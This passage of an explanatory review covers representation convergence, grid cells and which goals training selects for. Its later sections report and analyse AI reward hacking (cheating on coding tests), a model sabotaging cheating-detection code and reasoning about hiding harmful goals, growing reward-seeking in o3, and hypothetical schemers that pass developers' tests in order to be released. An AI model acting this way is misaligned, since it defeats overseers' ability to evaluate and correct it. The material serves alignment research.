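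*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. Each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the clusters together leave only one. Similarly, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

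Whether runs agree therefore depends on how abstractly researchers describe the networks. At the most abstract level, all these networks agree because they all add correctly. Agreement on a description is evidence about internal structure only if a network could have given the right answers without fitting that description, as a lookup table could here.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

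In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader claim that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some train on pictures and others on text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows.

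They measured similarity by checking whether two networks treat the same things as alike. Take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

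Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two lists for item $i$. Better language models generally had higher alignment scores with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that about 1.6 of every ten neighbours matched on average. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise, or poor agreement.

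Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and a bias towards simplicity leads networks to the same simple solutions. They also gave a proof for an idealised world in which each kind of data preserves all the information about events. Real captions and pictures each lose some of that information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that networks given different information can't converge completely. They added that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may also push networks towards similar designs.

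Later studies questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can seem more similar by chance. Some measures give wide networks positive scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings of pictures and captions, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only similarity above what chance usually produced.

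After this correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment, a measure that compares the similarities between all items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language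 models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection. They also found that, among recent language models, better reasoning scores no longer came with a closer match to vision models.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disputed the idea that convergence is only local. They connected all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links and found that the larger the models were, the more often their links joined the same items. Agreement was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

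In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) traced much of this conflict to the measures. About 88% of the links that vision and language models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test of shared links mostly repeats the local one. They also found that Gröger's correction can remove the global trend because it uses the best pair of layers. When they used a fixed layer instead, the trend in language-model size remained, so they consider global convergence an open question. They attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the larger collection, in which the ten nearest items are much closer together.

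*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis can't be judged true or false until its supporters specify which differences between representations to ignore. If any linear transformation is allowed, representations can match almost automatically on a small sample. If all distances must be the same, representations from networks of different designs generally can't match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further step of inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

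The evidence supports some shared structure, mostly at the level of broad categories. It doesn't establish that selection for capability produced this structure, because the networks learned from overlapping internet data. Comparing pictures with text only partly avoids this problem, since people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. Similar representations also don't imply similar computation. A Clock network and a Pizza network can arrange numbers on the same circles, so that each number has the same neighbours in both at that stage, yet add the numbers differently.

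### Grid cells in networks and brains

A trained network and a rat have no common ancestor, so finding the same structure in both might suggest that the task requires it. The best-known example is the grid cell, a type of neuron in the entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of several places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to track an animal's position from its speed and direction. The training also penalised large input and output weights and high activity. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, and others near walls or along bands, like cells found in rats. The units that responded to walls appeared earlier in training, just as the corresponding cells mature earlier in young rats.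 In square arenas, the regularly spaced places tended to form a rectangular lattice, whereas in rats they usually form a triangular one, even in square enclosures.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported triangular grids in a network trained on a similar task. The two results suggested that the need to track position might be enough to produce grid cells.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training networks with many different settings. The networks almost always learned to track position but almost never formed grids. Grids appeared when the researchers chose and finely tuned the networks' target outputs, but even then the units lacked important properties of real grid cells. The researchers concluded that earlier results may have depended more on design choices than on the task.

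Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a mathematical theory of these networks, replied that grids appeared exactly when their theory predicted them. They were defending the theory, but they also conceded that tracking position isn't enough to produce grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) notes that the theory relies on non-negative activity and on a particular pattern of target outputs. The paper offers an alternative in which the network's own equations make equal movements produce equal changes in activity. Grids then form without an extra term in the loss, but the researchers still built in an assumption about how the network should represent space.

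A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), gives a more favourable account. It reports that requiring an efficient code for position can produce triangular grids by itself, and that adding the task of tracking movement makes the grids align, as they do within a group of real grid cells. But no trained model had reproduced the mechanism that neuroscientists' hand-built models use to update position, which relies on cells that respond to both place and direction.

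*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported grid-like activity in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. A grid in a network is therefore not reliable evidence that the network uses it to track position.

A structure can appear in every run with new random weights and still depend on other design choices. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks developed grid-like units with every random seed tested. But the grids disappeared when the researchers hid more of the input, and another change cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3. The repeated runs therefore show only that the starting weights didn't matter much in that design. Researchers who already know what grid cells look like can also adjust a design until grid cells appear, so the published networks may resemble the brain partly because people selected them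 for the resemblance.

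## Which goals training selects for

Training can correct a false world model because the model eventually leads to a wrong prediction, which lowers performance. An unintended goal may never lower performance in training, because agents with quite different goals can behave identically there, earn the same reward, and start to behave differently only when conditions change.

### Four agents that collect coins

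Suppose developers reward an agent for collecting gold coins. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes four kinds of agent that could do well. The first wants gold coins, as the developers intended. The second wants a correlate of the intended outcome, such as any round gold object, and behaves the same way if coins are the only such objects in training. The third wants the reward itself. The fourth wants something else, such as to maximize the number of paperclips, and collects coins because it expects good performance in training to bring it power later. Carlsmith calls this kind of agent a schemer. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the current task.

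More varied training can separate an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues any round gold object. For example, the developers could scatter gold buttons around and give no reward for them. But varied training can't separate the coin collector from the reward-seeker while coins bring reward, because both collect coins. If something else brings reward by mistake, the reward-seeker pursues it and earns more, so training favours it. A schemer can also do whatever earns reward. An accurate reward therefore doesn't distinguish these three agents, and an inaccurate one favours the reward-seeker and the schemer, which the developers don't want. Coherence theorems don't distinguish the three either, because an agent can pursue any of these goals consistently.

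### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) presents a model for reasoning about which motives will prevail in training. It defines a motive as a pattern of computation that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. Reinforcement learning strengthens a motive when the actions it favours earn reward. The motive's final influence also depends on how likely it was before this reinforcement. For example, a motive may start out more likely because the agent has already learned to imitate people who have it. Mallen and Shlegeris loosely compare this process to Bayesian updating, with reinforcement in place of evidence.

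Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent writes computer code, and its reward depends on automatic tests and a score for style. Some of the tests are faulty, so correct code fails them. In each round of training, multiply each motive's influence by the average reward it earns, then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

| Motive | Average reward | Initial influence | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
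|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code that does what the user asked | 0.90 | 60% | 20% | under 1% |
| Pass the tests | 0.98 | 30% | 54% | 31% |
| Get reward | 1.00 | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| Gain power later | 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The first motive loses reward on the faulty tests, and the second loses some by ignoring style. The fourth loses a little because reasoning about long-term plans takes effort. After 20 rounds, a motive that started with an advantage has the most influence, but after 100 rounds, the motive that earns the most reward does. If all four earned the same reward, each would keep the influence its initial probability gave it.

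Real training may stop well before the most rewarded motive becomes dominant. Mallen and Shlegeris think that much of language models' behaviour still comes from the text they were first trained on. Many models probably finish training without exploiting flaws in the reward, because they never tried the exploits and so training never reinforced them.

An ad hoc mixture of narrow motives, one for each kind of task, could also earn the maximum reward. General motives such as seeking reward have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, but a mixture may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

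Developers also select among finished models, and this changes which motives succeed. For example, they might test a model by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A simple reward-seeker would accept and be detected, but a schemer that wanted the developers to release it would refuse. Discarding the models that fail could therefore favour either models with the intended motive or competent schemers.

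The model describes behaviour and does not imply that a network contains a separate part for each motive. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model also leaves out an agent's reflection on its own goals, which might be the main influence on them. The model would also predict poorly if chance events early in training determined which behaviours an agent ever tried.

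### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which goals simple agents learn when more than one goal would earn the reward during training. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

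The agent still touches the coin often, because the coin may lie on its route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Because the coin had always been beside a wall, the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued right. But the agent's critic, a second component that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different correlate of the same reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

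In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the way it learned.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the intended goal and the one the agent learns are imperfectly correlated in training. The researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent found them before it earned any reward.

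In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels was enough to prevent most of the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough. Varying the goal's position helped less in mazes, where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top-right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

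### A target that researchers could move

These experiments concern behaviour, so they don't show whether the agents contained anything like a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length.

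Halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

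They then raised a single number, out of 32,768, at a position of their choice. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the edit sometimes failed, and it worked better for places near the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

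This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an internal representation of a target that steers behaviour. But the network's goal is spread across several overlapping records of the cheese and a separate tendency to head for the corner, and the surroundings affect whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

### Learning to exploit rewards

The associations a language model has learned in earlier training can affect what it learns from a reward. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the cheats. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of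 its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful ones. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Conventional safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but not in all tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting.

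Cheating earned the same reward under either set of instructions, yet the model's other behaviour differed greatly. Rewarded behaviour therefore doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on human writing associates forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour, so reinforcing one strengthens the others. The study measured the model's conduct and stated reasoning but did not identify an internal goal.

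*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) repeated the main result in a simpler, public training environment, with four or five runs per condition. Inoculation prompting again reduced the wider misconduct. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training the model on invented documents instead of instructing it. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief in the documents, but learning to exploit rewards still made it behave worse elsewhere. Such documents could change what the model learned by creating a new association, but not by overriding an existing one.

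A model can also exploit a reward without wanting it. It may have learned a few tricks that raise its score without representing reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores their work. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The first copy would break the promise more often if the model sought reward, and the second would do so more often if the model followed the leadership.

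The researchers applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between other authorities changed little. The behavioural selection model would predict this if seeking reward earned slightly more reward than the alternatives. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The method also can't distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, because both follow the grader.

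### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection favours genes that lead to more descendants, but people want food, love and status, and many use contraception. Writers on AI risk often cite this as a precedent for training that produces unintended goals. Langosco and colleagues also cite it, and point out that an animal can learn more easily from frequent events such as meals than from its eventual number of descendants.

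Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution selects genes, which build a brain that then learns for a lifetime from its own reward signals. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Evolution therefore has much less control over what each brain learns than gradient descent has over what a network learns.

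Pope also argues that the difference between ancestral and modern human behaviour isn't an example of goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent had the same weights when the coin moved, but a person born today learns from today's world, so in machine-learning terms ancestral and modern humans come from different training runs.

Pope concludes that forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* says this goes too far because the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Another reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. According to Pope, whatever a non-human animal learns is lost when it dies. But young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults.

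Pope's point about training runs is a good objection to the example of contraception, but it doesn't affect the simpler observation that ancestral animals sought food and sex without any idea of reproductive success. Selection for an outcome can therefore produce creatures that want other things. This doesn't show how often gradient descent does the same. CoinRun is better evidence because it involves gradient descent and has no second level of learning. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the related criticism that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would kill everyone, support their central claim with the evolutionary analogy instead of evidence.

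### Counting possible goals

Another way to predict an AI's goals is to count the possibilities. An agent that wants coins or reward needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples. There are more possible schemers, so training should be more likely to produce one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument but relies on a weaker, "hazy" version. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training prevents it. Counting alone can mislead because training may favor some goals over others. In Carlsmith's analogy, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

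In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They consider a network trained on 992 of the 100 million sums of two four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 fail on most of the others, but real networks learn to add. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any.

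The result of a count also depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The phrase "a random goal" is at least as ambiguous.

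Defenders of counting arguments replied that the count should be of settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Because of simplicity bias, this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that this count still favours schemers, because a description that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

Another commenter pointed to CoinRun. Countless strange goals would fit a training set in which 2% of the coins are in random places, yet the agents mostly learned to seek the coin. But those agents were too simple to scheme. If an agent understands its training and expects to benefit from doing well, more training levels can't rule out any of its possible long-term goals, because it would produce the rewarded behaviour whichever one it had. CoinRun is therefore good evidence against counting arguments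 about simple agents, but weak evidence about schemers.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal apart from its behaviour. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies in a pond where every small black dot is a fly, and they think there is no further fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots. They expect training to produce many habits that depend on context, without a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal. The maze network partly supports them, since its tendencies depend on context, but the researchers could also redirect it by editing a record of its target. What an agent is aiming at also makes a practical difference once someone moves the coin.

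Even if schemers outnumber other agents, selection can outweigh the difference. In the invented example, seeking power earned 1% less than seeking reward. Over 1,000 rounds, that would reduce its influence relative to seeking reward by a factor of about 23,000, more than enough to cancel a thousandfold advantage in numbers. Carlsmith expects schemers to have some disadvantage of this kind because they need extra reasoning, but acknowledges that it could be too small to matter. Nobody has measured it in a capable model. Carlsmith puts the chance that training would produce a schemer at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its situation. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.
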